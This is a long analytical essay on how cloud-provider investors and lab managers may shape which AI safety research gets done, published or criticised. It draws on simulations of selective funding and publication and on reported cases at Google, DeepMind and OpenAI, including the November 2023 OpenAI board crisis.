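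Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the theory in 1979, had warned that the drugs could make an irregular heartbeat worse and that most patients needed no treatment. His colleagues judged a drug by whether patients lived, which was expensive and took years to find out. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged it by whether the irregular beats stopped, which took days or weeks. Drug companies chose to work with Morganroth and Winkle. The companies arranged for Morganroth to chair their conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate such drugs, where one presenter called measuring cardiac deaths "unreasonably expensive". Counting irregular beats gradually became the standard method, even among researchers without industry money.

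Morganroth had held the same views before the companies hired him. Many researchers with industry funding also helped lead the trial that exposed the drugs' dangers, which they probably wouldn't have done if the money had changed their opinions. But the companies cancelled Winkle's contracts after he found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously. Colleagues who heard about this may have feared losing their own funding, and that fear could have played a part alongside the companies' selection of researchers.

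Holman and Bruner built a simulation to rule out fear and unconscious bias, adapting one by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. Twenty scientists choose between two treatments, A and B. A works 50% of the time and B 45%, but the scientists do not know this. In each round, they use whichever treatment they think is better. They then update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, following Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

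In Holman and Bruner's simulation, some scientists run more trials than others, from 50 to 100 a round. They also use different methods, so two people who test the same drug may disagree about what counts as a success. To represent this, the simulation draws each scientist's success rate for B from a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 45%, and their rate for A from one centred on 50%. Some scientists end up with methods that make B look better than A. From time to time a scientist leaves and a newcomer copies the method of someone who is still there. The probability of copying scientist *k* is *k*'s share of the remaining scientists' trials, because productive scientists train more students.

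Industry sells treatment B. In the main runs, it funds every scientist whose method gives B a success rate above 48%, three percentage points higher than B's true rate. The money pays for 20 or 100 extra trials a round and does not change anyone's method. If nineteen scientists each run 75 trials, each has a 5.3% chance of training the next newcomer. If industry then pays for one of them to run 100 more, that scientist's chance rises to 11.5%, and colleagues also see more data in which B does well.

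Communities of scientists whose methods varied more settled on the better treatment less often, even without industry money. Industry funding reduced their success further, and larger grants reduced it more. When all the scientists used the same method, industry could not select scientists by method, so its money did not reduce their success.

Holman and Bruner then added a public funding agency that supported any scientist who ran more than 75 trials a round, and the results got worse. A scientist who ran 60 trials alone and another 20 with industry money would qualify, so the agency ended up rewarding scientists whom industry had already chosen. When the agency ignored the trials that industry had paid for, its funding helped the community considerably.

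The simulation shows that selection can mislead a field of honest people, but not that it often does. Its scientists never criticise one another's methods, although real scientists do so all the time. It also concerns competing answers to one question, whereas a research agenda determines which questions people ask. The nearest equivalent in a lab would be a choice between ways of testing a safeguard. If quick automated tests tend to make a product look safe and months of attacks by experts do not, the researchers who prefer the quick tests will finish more studies and train more newcomers.

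Drug companies paid researchers directly, but a cloud provider pays a lab, and the lab's managers decide who gets the resources. Selection can work inside a lab only if the provider's interests influence those decisions, for instance through a revenue target. A provider could also select between labs by investing in one whose agenda already suited it. That lab would ask the same questions under any funder, so the provider would not have shaped its research by omission. But the lab would grow faster than its competitors, and the field would study fewer of the questions the provider disliked.

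### Data, chips and logs that only the provider holds

Some labs rent most of their compute from other companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes. The owner of the machines may know things the lab does not, such as who entered a data centre, which servers failed, how its chips work, or what customers did with a model they bought through its platform.

A researcher might want to know whether criminals misuse the lab's model more often through the provider's platform than through the lab's own service. If only the provider has the platform's logs, the lab has to ask for them, and the provider's lawyers may take months to reply because its customers expect privacy. If the researcher has to finish the paper before then, it will cover only the lab's direct customers, even though the provider never refused the request.

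A provider could plausibly limit a lab's research if it holds records that the lab can't get elsewhere, though this is less well documented than competition for compute. Outside researchers depend on labs in a similar way. OpenAI has said that some research on aligning AI with human intentions depends on advanced models and large amounts of compute, and that independent researchers often find it hard to do.

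The evidence would be a request for access, the time the provider took to answer, and any limits it set on use of the data. If the lab never asked, published studies of misuse might still repeatedly cover direct customers and leave out those who came through a cloud platform. Privacy law could produce the same pattern. To tell the provider's influence from that of privacy law, one could check whether the provider shares similar logs for studies that pose no risk to its business.

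### Restraint by research managers

A manager can exercise anticipatory restraint simply because they believe an investor would object. Suppose a manager has forty proposals and can approve six. One concerns the provider's data centres, and the manager expects that approving it would lead to an awkward phone call. The manager rejects it and tells the researcher that other work has priority, which is also true of the other 33 rejected proposals. The researcher concludes that the subject is unwelcome and does not propose it again. After two or three years, new staff may not know that anyone wanted to study it.

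Evidence of this influence is best early on, when researchers still propose projects the provider might dislike. An early list of ideas may include a project that is missing from the final plan, or a message may mention the provider's likely reaction. Once researchers stop proposing such projects, those records no longer appear, and investigators have to rely on people who remember why the proposals stopped.

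Small projects are the most informative about why a lab avoids sensitive questions. A lab can credibly say that it has no room for an experiment with 1,000 chips, but a study of market concentration might need two people and almost no compute. If a lab avoided small sensitive studies while approving other small studies of similar value, a shortage of compute could not be the reason. The lab might still lack the right experts, or think that universities would do the work better.

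Published agendas are less useful because they list only the topics a lab kept. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced four research areas for its Anthropic Institute: economic diffusion, threats and resilience, AI systems in the wild, and AI-driven research and development. Any topic in the table above could fit under one of these headings. An outsider would need to see the rejected proposals to tell whether managers had held anything back.

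### Ring-fenced compute

A lab could protect safety research by reserving compute for it that managers cannot move to products or other research. If OpenAI had done this in 2023, its executives could not have turned down the Superalignment team's requests for compute until the team had used up its share.

Gan's model suggests that a lab can make such a promise before anyone knows how well safety research will work, with little downside. This held for the fixed shares that Gan tested, unless the research also made models more capable. In the baseline case, a lab that takes compute from customers for safety does best to take more of it early. This schedule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51% if going at full speed carries a 75% chance, and to 14% if it carries a 25% chance. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how much safety research achieves, but they suggest that a pledge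 is badly designed if most of the compute can arrive in its fourth year.

A pledge also needs a clear trigger and amount. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that labs commit 25% of compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on an index of AI capability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169. The 25% figure is based on the share of capital costs that nuclear plants often spend on safety. The analogy is loose, but the proposal at least sets a rough deadline.

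Labs would also have to agree on what counts as safety research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies change or redescribe their projects to get around it. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. A ring fence that followed this rule would keep out relabelled product work, but also some real safety research that makes models more capable.

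Larsen and Dean propose that labs log every computing job, classify it and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. They concede in the supplements to *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) that their basic method would not withstand a determined effort to cheat, but they think stronger measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the lab's compute, the error could exceed the entire 4% that goes to research outside capabilities in their first illustration.

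Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems so that they can monitor, among other things, how it divides its compute. Without such access, outsiders may not know how much compute a lab has in total. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 could equal 1 million to 2.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The range is wide because Epoch did not know how Google divides its chips between the lab and other uses. A fifth of the lower figure is 200,000 chips, while a tenth of the higher one is 250,000, so outsiders who knew only what share went to safety research could not tell how much compute that was.

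Compute used for safety research is easier to track when safety researchers have their own team, though working alongside other teams may make their research more useful. OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research division, and Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, thought that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

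Ring-fencing compute protects the amount of safety research but not its range. A lab could keep a promise to spend 20% of its compute on safety in full, yet use it only for questions that no investor would object to. To protect sensitive topics, it would have to reserve part of the compute for them, or let people who do not answer to its managers choose some of the projects. Those people should be careful about rewarding past output, because giving compute to whoever had published most would favour researchers who already had plenty, much like the public agency in Holman and Bruner's simulation. They could take into account how much compute each applicant had used before, but they could not approve a project that nobody dared to propose or supply logs that only the provider holds.

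## How can money affect which results a lab publishes?

A safety study that gets compute and produces a result still has to pass several reviews before anyone outside the lab can read it, and an investor's interests could affect each review. Investigators have better evidence about this stage than about studies that nobody proposed, because they can compare the researchers' drafts with what the lab released.

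### From draft to release

Suppose a lab finds that the filters on its investor's cloud platform miss some of the content they should block. Colleagues check the method, and one asks for a hundred more tests because the finding is surprising. That is good practice if the colleague would also have asked for more tests had the filters seemed to work. Otherwise, unwelcome results need more evidence than welcome ones, and some researchers will give up on publishing them.

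The lab's lawyers and communications staff review the draft next, before anyone has spoken to the provider. The contract with the provider protects confidential information about its systems, and nobody is sure whether a leak rate counts as confidential. A careful lawyer removes the provider's name rather than ask. The communications staff suggest delaying publication until after the two companies announce a joint product in two weeks.

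Researchers normally warn a company about a security flaw before publishing it, so the lab sends the provider a copy of the paper. If the provider asks for a milder conclusion, that is an instruction, but the researchers may already have softened the draft to avoid an unpleasant reply. They might replace a sentence about how often the provider's filters failed with "safeguards may perform differently across platforms", which is true but doesn't tell customers which platform to worry about.

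Managers also choose how to release a result. They can publish a full paper with its data, a short blog post, a paragraph in a system card (the document in which a lab describes its tests of a new model), or nothing. A blog post may reach more people than a paper, but readers can't check the result if the post leaves out the method and the failed runs.

The lab might make every one of these changes to protect its own sales, whoever its investors were.

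### How genuine results can mislead

Selective publication can mislead people even when every published result is true. Suppose an outsider thinks a safeguard is equally likely to be sound or leaky. Attackers get through a sound safeguard in 10% of tests and a leaky one in 40%. The lab runs ten fair tests, and attackers get through in four of them.

Attackers fail in 60% of tests if the safeguard is leaky and in 90% if it is sound, so a failed attack is two-thirds as likely with a leaky safeguard as with a sound one. A successful attack is four times as likely, at 40% compared with 10%. Multiplying these ratios gives the odds that the safeguard is leaky.

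| Results the lab releases | Odds of leaky to sound | Probability that it is leaky |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | (0.6/0.9)^6 × (0.4/0.1)^4 ≈ 22.5 | 96% |
| Only the six reassuring ones | (0.6/0.9)^6 ≈ 0.09 | 8% |

The outsider has reasoned correctly from the published results both times.

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner studied this effect in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), using a simulation related to Holman and Bruner's, except that treatment B is slightly better than treatment A. They added policymakers, who run no tests and initially doubt B. The policymakers revise their beliefs using results from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who wants them to prefer A but never invents or alters a result.

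The propagandist can pass on only the scientists' results in which B happened to do badly ("selective sharing"), or run new tests of B and release only the unfavourable results ("biased production"). A lab that withholds its own bad results is doing something close to biased production. A cloud provider that quotes only the reassuring papers in its sales material is practising selective sharing, and could mislead its customers even if the lab had published everything.

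Under selective sharing, the scientists often became almost certain that B was better while the policymakers became almost certain that it was worse. Weatherall and colleagues describe the average change in a policymaker's confidence in B, from one round to the next, as

*B*(*t*+1) = *Y*_P × *Y*_S × *B*(*t*)

Here *Y*_S is the scientists' effect and is always above 1, while *Y*_P is the propagandist's effect and is always below 1. If their product is below 1, the policymakers' beliefs get worse with every round, so a long scientific debate helps the propagandist. *Y*_S rises when policymakers listen to more scientists. Larger studies also protect policymakers, because such studies are less likely to give misleading results by chance.

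Biased production works best with very small studies. Suppose B works 55% of the time and the propagandist can afford to test it on 1,000 patients. A single study of all 1,000 has less than a one in a thousand chance of making B look worse than A. If the propagandist instead runs 100 studies of ten patients each, about 26 will make B look worse. With 1,000 studies of one patient each, B will fail in about 450, and if the propagandist publishes only those, B will seem never to work. Similarly, a lab that evaluates a safeguard with many short tests has a larger number of reassuring results to choose from than one that commits to a single long test.

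Releasing one worrying result for every reassuring one would not solve the problem. Weatherall and colleagues also simulated a journalist who always reported one result for each side. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random.

The simulated policymakers take every result at face value, whereas real regulators know that a lab has something to sell and can discount its claims. But the simulated policymakers can also hear from independent scientists, while in reality outsiders often cannot test an unreleased AI model at all. The simulation's propagandist intends to deceive, but the ten tests would mislead an outsider just as badly if four well-meaning reviewers had each asked for more evidence to support the bad results.

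### Google's "sensitive topics" review

In June 2020, Google began requiring its researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing certain subjects, according to employees quoted in Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). The list included bias in Google's own services, systems that recommend content, China, the oil industry, insurance and telecoms. Oil companies and insurers buy cloud services, so Google may have wanted to avoid offending customers, or it may have listed any subject likely to attract reporters. A list like this lets a company protect a business partner without the partner asking.

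Reuters found three papers that Google had asked authors to change. For a paper on recommendation systems, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they should not hide from the real challenges. The draft had raised "concerns" that such systems could spread disinformation and cause political polarisation. The published version said that the systems could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". In a paper on understanding a foreign language, the authors softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes.

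The third paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. Nicholas Carlini, a co-author, later emailed hundreds of colleagues about what he called "deeply insidious" edits by Google's lawyers. *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (Dastin and Dave, 2021) reports that the lawyers required "concerns" to become "considerations" and "dangers" to become "risks", and had the authors delete the finding about copyrighted text. Google did publish the paper, and replied that it had no objection to the subject but had edited thoroughly because the paper used some legal terms inaccurately. That may explain why the lawyers cut the word "breach", but "dangers" is not a legal term.

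Google asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to retract a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it. Google used such models in its search engine. Gebru had written the paper with Emily Bender of the University of Washington and others. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the draft warned about the models' energy use, training data too large to check for bias, and research effort diverted from other approaches. Gebru left in December 2020. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

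Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that Gebru and her co-authors had allowed one day for a review that needed two weeks, and had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. He later told staff that citing environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" was a problem. Gebru defended the citation. Even if Dean's criticisms were correct, Google could have treated the paper unfairly by holding it to a stricter standard than other papers. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but "never for the quality of the literature review". According to Vice, an employee group wrote in a letter that 41% of internal reviews and approvals came after the deadline. One researcher's experience and a protest group's figures are limited evidence, but both suggest that Google did not usually enforce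 these rules.

In all these disputes the pressure came from Google, which owned the research division and sold the products involved. No outside investor appears in the reports. Google declined to comment on the Reuters story in December, but in February 2021 Dean told staff that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing" and that a senior colleague would clarify the rules.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

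In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. It cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research.

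*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers also needed several approvals to publish. This can hold back many papers even if each reviewer is fairly permissive. If four people must agree and each independently blocks one paper in ten, about a third of papers will be blocked.

The pressure came from DeepMind's managers and its owner, which wanted to keep useful techniques from competitors. The reported embargo rules are formal instructions, but they could lead to influence without instructions if researchers stopped writing papers that they expected reviewers to block.

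Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports scientists' accounts that DeepMind held back both research showing that Google's models performed worse and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Protecting Google's reputation does not fully explain this, because a company that only wanted to look better than its rivals would have published the research on OpenAI's models. Perhaps DeepMind was worried about helping attackers, or wanted to avoid a public quarrel with OpenAI.

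A six-month publication delay keeps a new technique from competitors during that time. The same delay may do more damage to a paper about a product flaw, because customers could be using the next version by the time they read it.

Strict publication rules may also change who works at a lab. Tom Hurd, whose company Zeki Data tracks AI researchers' jobs, told Nolan that DeepMind's staff losses coincided with its tighter publication rules. In 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired only about two. Current and former staff also mentioned higher pay and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they listed, so the publication rules may account for little of the change. But if the people who care most about publishing leave, DeepMind will face fewer objections to its rules.

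### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025, WIRED reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left as the company grew more reluctant to publish unfavourable findings, such as research on job losses (summarised in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, 2025). One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

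Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects but, as the leading AI developer, also had to take responsibility for outcomes. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who is known for managing political crises. An economist whose boss looks after the company's reputation can tell which findings would be welcome without being given an order.

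Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, complained about the company's publication reviews when he resigned in October 2024. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that the constraints had "become too much" for him. He also thought some constraints were reasonable in industry and said he had helped write OpenAI's policies, which makes him a more convincing witness than someone who opposed all review.

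OpenAI has since published more on the subject. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which the company filed under "Global Affairs", sorts 921 occupations by whether they face automation, reorganisation, growth or little change. In October, OpenAI released data on 165 kinds of work activity, described in *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026). Outsiders can use the data to reach conclusions OpenAI might not have published itself, although the data cover how people use ChatGPT, not who has lost a job. Both releases came after the criticism, so they are weak evidence about what happened in 2025.

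The accounts of the departures blame OpenAI itself and do not mention Microsoft or any other investor. Anthropic's publications also make investor pressure a less likely cause. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, includes an extreme scenario in which nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030. If cloud providers in general discouraged research on job losses, Anthropic would have had as much reason as OpenAI to avoid it. The comparison is imperfect because the same scenario has the economy growing by 15% a year, which might appeal to investors.

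### Good reasons to withhold a result

A lab may have to withhold details that would help someone break into its systems or make a weapon. It may also want to keep a training technique from competitors, protect personal data, or correct a mistake before publishing. A lab that simply wants to avoid embarrassment can give any of these reasons too.

One check is whether the lab has withheld more than its stated reason requires. A lab worried about attackers could usually keep secret the exact prompts that get past a filter and still publish how often the filter fails, which is what customers mainly need to know. Similarly, a competitor could copy a new training method from a paper but would learn little of value from reading that Google Translate makes mistakes.

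What the lab did with the result can also help show why it didn't publish. If it was worried about security, it should have told whoever could fix the flaw and been willing to publish once they had. A draft that is still unpublished a year after the fix suggests another motive.

When a lab cites security as its reason for withholding details of successful attacks, outsiders can also check whether it withholds details of failed ones. An attack that failed against the lab's own model may still work on someone else's, so describing it can be just as dangerous. A lab that publishes detailed accounts only of the attacks its model survived is probably not choosing them for security reasons.

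These checks can expose a lab's self-interest, but they do not show that an investor influenced the lab. Showing that would require comparing how the lab handles results about the investor's products with how it handles equally embarrassing results about companies it does not depend on. If the lab named the other companies and published promptly, but delayed papers about its investor or left out the investor's name, its dependence on the investor would be a likely explanation.

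### Publication rights and study registers

A lab could give its researchers a fixed right to publish. For example, a finished study might go out 90 days after the authors submit it for review unless the lab gives a written reason from a short list. A reviewer could then no longer hold up a paper by doing nothing. Reviewers could remove dangerous details and trade secrets and add a reply, but could not change the conclusions.

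Such a right could also make managers less likely to hold back a paper for fear of angering an investor, because they could truthfully say that the lab had no power to stop it. The lab's contract with a cloud provider could set a similar limit by letting the provider see a paper about its security early but giving it only a fixed time to respond.

Working with outside researchers can also help get results published. Bender, a tenured university professor, did not need Google's permission to publish, and a version of her paper with Gebru appeared online in January 2021 without Google's name on it. A formal right to publish helps less if researchers are afraid to use it, and it doesn't help if the study was never started.

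A public register of planned studies would show outsiders how many results are missing. Medicine has such registers partly because drug companies left unfavourable trials unpublished. Before starting, researchers would record the question, the method, the number of tests and the date by which they would report. In the safeguard example, the register would list ten tests, but the outsider would see only six results. If the outsider assumed that attackers had got through in the other four, the probability that the safeguard was leaky would return to 96%. The outsider would still be misled if they assumed that the missing tests were like the published ones.

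Registering the number of tests in advance would also make it harder to split one large study into many small ones and choose among them afterwards. Weatherall and colleagues suggest giving scientists more credit for one large study, even if it finds no effect, than for several small ones with surprising results.

AI researchers may run dozens of quick experiments in a week, and few would register them all. Some registered titles would reveal a weakness or an unreleased product, so an independent body might have to keep those entries sealed for a time. A register could also discourage the research it is meant to make public, because a lab that had to explain every missing result would have a new reason not to start a study that might embarrass it. A register would therefore work best for tests that a lab has to run anyway, such as those it requires before it releases a model.

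## How can money affect which criticisms staff raise?

Employees who disagree with their lab can object in a meeting, write to the board or talk to a regulator. If they stay silent, it is often because they expect speaking up to harm them or to change nothing. An investor can affect both expectations without knowing that these employees exist.

### Leaving or speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two ways people can respond when they think their organisation is getting worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Managers take complaints more seriously when they believe the person might otherwise leave. But if leaving is very easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

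Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most work). She testified in 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she had watched OpenAI shift its focus from research toward products. At the end of 2024, OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team. She could have looked for another job there but saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left.

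Labs pay staff partly in shares that "vest", or become theirs, over several years. Anyone who resigns gives up the shares that have not yet vested. Managers know this, so they are less likely to believe a threat to resign from someone who would lose a lot of money by leaving.

Hirschman also discussed American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but neither resigned nor protested in public, because they believed they could do more good from inside the government. A safety researcher may reason the same way, and may sometimes be right. But the researcher can use the same reasoning every year to justify staying without protesting publicly, however bad things get.

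### How silence spreads

In *Organizational Silence* (2000), the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that whole workforces keep quiet about problems nearly everyone can see because staff come to share the beliefs that speaking up is dangerous and not worth the effort. Managers encourage these beliefs when they dislike bad news, assume they know best or treat disagreement as disloyalty. Staff then talk to each other, and those who hear about a colleague's bad experience learn to keep quiet too.

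Suppose an engineer complains that the filters on an investor's cloud platform are weak, and a month later moves to a duller project. Even if the move had nothing to do with the complaint, colleagues who hear the story will be more careful about criticising the investor.

Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin later interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. The sample was small and unrelated to AI, but it suggests that silence is common in ordinary workplaces, so silence at a lab would not implicate its investors.

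The right remedy also depends on why staff stay silent. Protecting them from dismissal helps if they are afraid to complain, but not if they think managers will ignore the complaint.

### Pay held in shares

Suppose an employee who is thinking of publicly criticising the lab has $2 million in vested shares that they cannot yet sell and another $1 million that will vest later. They see a 5% chance that the criticism would delay the lab's stock market listing and cut the value of all their shares by a fifth, which is an expected loss of $30,000. They also see a 10% chance of losing their job, and with it the unvested shares, which is an expected loss of $100,000.

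The employee has more to fear from dismissal than from a lower share price. But a thousand colleagues with the same holdings would each also face a $30,000 expected loss from the delay, or $30 million in total, so they have a reason to discourage the criticism even if no manager or investor cares about it.

Staff would own shares under almost any investor, so this pressure is not by itself influence by omission. But if the criticism concerns a cloud provider that is about to lead the lab's next funding round, the employee might put the chance of a costly delay at 20%, which raises the expected loss on their shares from $30,000 to $120,000. If they stay quiet because of the extra $90,000, their silence is due to that particular investor.

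Staff sometimes know what an investor wants to see before it invests more. The technology news site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from *Musk v. Altman*, including a deposition by Mira Murati, who was a senior OpenAI executive in 2022. Her notes from that year recorded that the goal people at the company cited most was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said OpenAI had to reach that goal to justify Microsoft's next investment, of up to $10 billion. Anyone who wanted to hold back a product that year knew that a delay might put the investment at risk. The documents GeekWire describes do not show that anyone kept quiet for this reason, and they are a partial record that Musk's side selected to support his case.

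Staff can also stay quiet for legal reasons before a stock market listing. US securities law restricts what a company may say publicly while it prepares to sell shares, so the company's lawyers usually tell employees to say little. Silence during this period is therefore poor evidence that staff are afraid to speak.

### OpenAI's crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's best-known internal dispute shows how shares and an investor's offer can affect what staff say, although in that case most of them spoke out.

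At the time, a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI. One director, Tasha McCauley, testified that when she joined in 2018 she believed the organisation was "structured to resist pressure from investors". On 17 November 2023, she and three other directors, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, dismissed Altman. Publicly, they said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Toner testified that the dismissal had no single cause, and described a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026).

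Safety was involved, at least indirectly. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, recounts Murati's testimony that Altman had once wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board.

Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, testified that before the vote he had spent at least a year considering whether to remove Altman, according to the radio station 94.1 The Duke (2026). That delay suggests that criticising Altman was difficult even for one of the most senior people at the company, but it doesn't suggest that Microsoft was the obstacle.

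The board did not consult Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, before dismissing Altman. Murati, whom the board had chosen as interim chief executive, called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. On Sunday night, Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. He later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated that hiring the team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested shares.

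On Monday, OpenAI employees published a letter threatening to join Altman at Microsoft unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed the letter.

Many of them also stood to lose an upcoming sale of staff shares to the venture capital firm Thrive Capital. *Harvard Law Review*'s *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) notes that during the crisis, investors were pulling out of such purchases and considering valuing their OpenAI shares at zero. The sale went ahead in February 2024, after Altman's return, and valued the company at $80 billion, nearly three times its $29 billion valuation the year before.

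The article calls OpenAI's employees and Microsoft "superstakeholders". They had a claim on the company's profits, as shareholders do, but also supplied labour and compute that it could not operate without. OpenAI had designed its structure to keep ordinary shareholders from overruling the board, but that structure gave little protection against those who could shut the company down by leaving or switching off the servers.

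In Hirschman's terms, Microsoft's job offer made exit easier for Altman's supporters, which strengthened their voice. Employees who agreed with the board had no similar offer, and colleagues could see whose names were missing from the letter. Some people may have signed for that reason, and some who privately supported the board may have kept quiet.

Staff could also have had motives other than money. The board had given them almost no explanation, many of them liked Altman, and a mass departure would have ended research they cared about. Sutskever also signed, and he testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed. CTech reports that he had stayed off the internet that weekend and at first did not know about Microsoft's plans or the staff revolt. By 2026, his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $7 billion. Saving the company protected both his research and his shares,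 so we cannot tell from his signature which mattered more to him.

Thrive had no cloud platform to protect, so the threat to the share sale would have been much the same if OpenAI had never dealt with Microsoft. But few companies besides Microsoft had the money and computers to take on the whole staff within days, as its job offer required, and most of those that did were also cloud providers.

### Microsoft's part in choosing the new board

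On Tuesday 21 November, Altman texted with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about who should join a new board. When Altman asked whether one candidate would be acceptable, Nadella answered "No". Scott gave another a "strong strong no". The court first released the messages with most names blacked out. A fuller version came out during the trial, and GeekWire identified the candidate Scott rejected as Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business. Nadella also objected to Bing Gordon, who had spent 14 years on Amazon's board.

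Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Smith called Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, "too risky", but Summers joined the board. Bret Taylor also joined, and D'Angelo kept his seat. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, became a director in March 2024. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (Meyer, 2023) describes the overall result as favourable to the company.

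Nadella testified that he had objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to competitors. GeekWire reported that he also said Altman and others at OpenAI had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. He denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, according to People Matters. He said he wanted to stop OpenAI's staff from joining or founding a rival. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

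Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested for the board had a background in safety. Nadella said he did not think safety was the problem, and that the board needed enough maturity to make sure OpenAI didn't "blow up". Campbell testified that the new directors' lack of safety experience had worried her. Nadella could have been wrong about what the board needed without wanting it to pay less attention to safety.

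Microsoft told Altman which board candidates it disliked, which is much closer to instruction than to influence by omission. But its messages were about directors, and in them Microsoft did not ask OpenAI to silence anyone or drop any research. The trial did not settle whether Microsoft had behaved improperly. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge dismissed the case.

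### What staff could have inferred

Employees can only draw lessons from what they know, and much of Microsoft's part in the crisis stayed private until 2026.

| What Microsoft did | When staff could learn of it | What they might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues | Immediately | Microsoft will support the chief executive against the board |
| Described itself, through Nadella, as "below them, above them and around them" | Immediately, from a podcast | Microsoft could carry on without OpenAI's board |
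| Objected to possible directors | 2026, from court records | Microsoft can keep people it dislikes off the board |

Nadella told the court that his podcast remark was about technology, not control, but an employee who heard it in November 2023 would not have had that explanation.

Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats within a week. Someone who wanted to challenge him in 2024 might have concluded from this that Microsoft would not tolerate a challenge. They could as easily have concluded that a board should not dismiss a popular chief executive without explaining why, or that Altman was too well liked to remove. In the testimony these reports describe, no one says they held back a criticism for fear of Microsoft.

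Staff who learned to fear Altman would avoid criticising him on any subject, while those who learned to fear Microsoft would avoid criticising its products and contracts but might still complain about Altman. An anonymous survey could include separate questions about criticising Altman and criticising Microsoft.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

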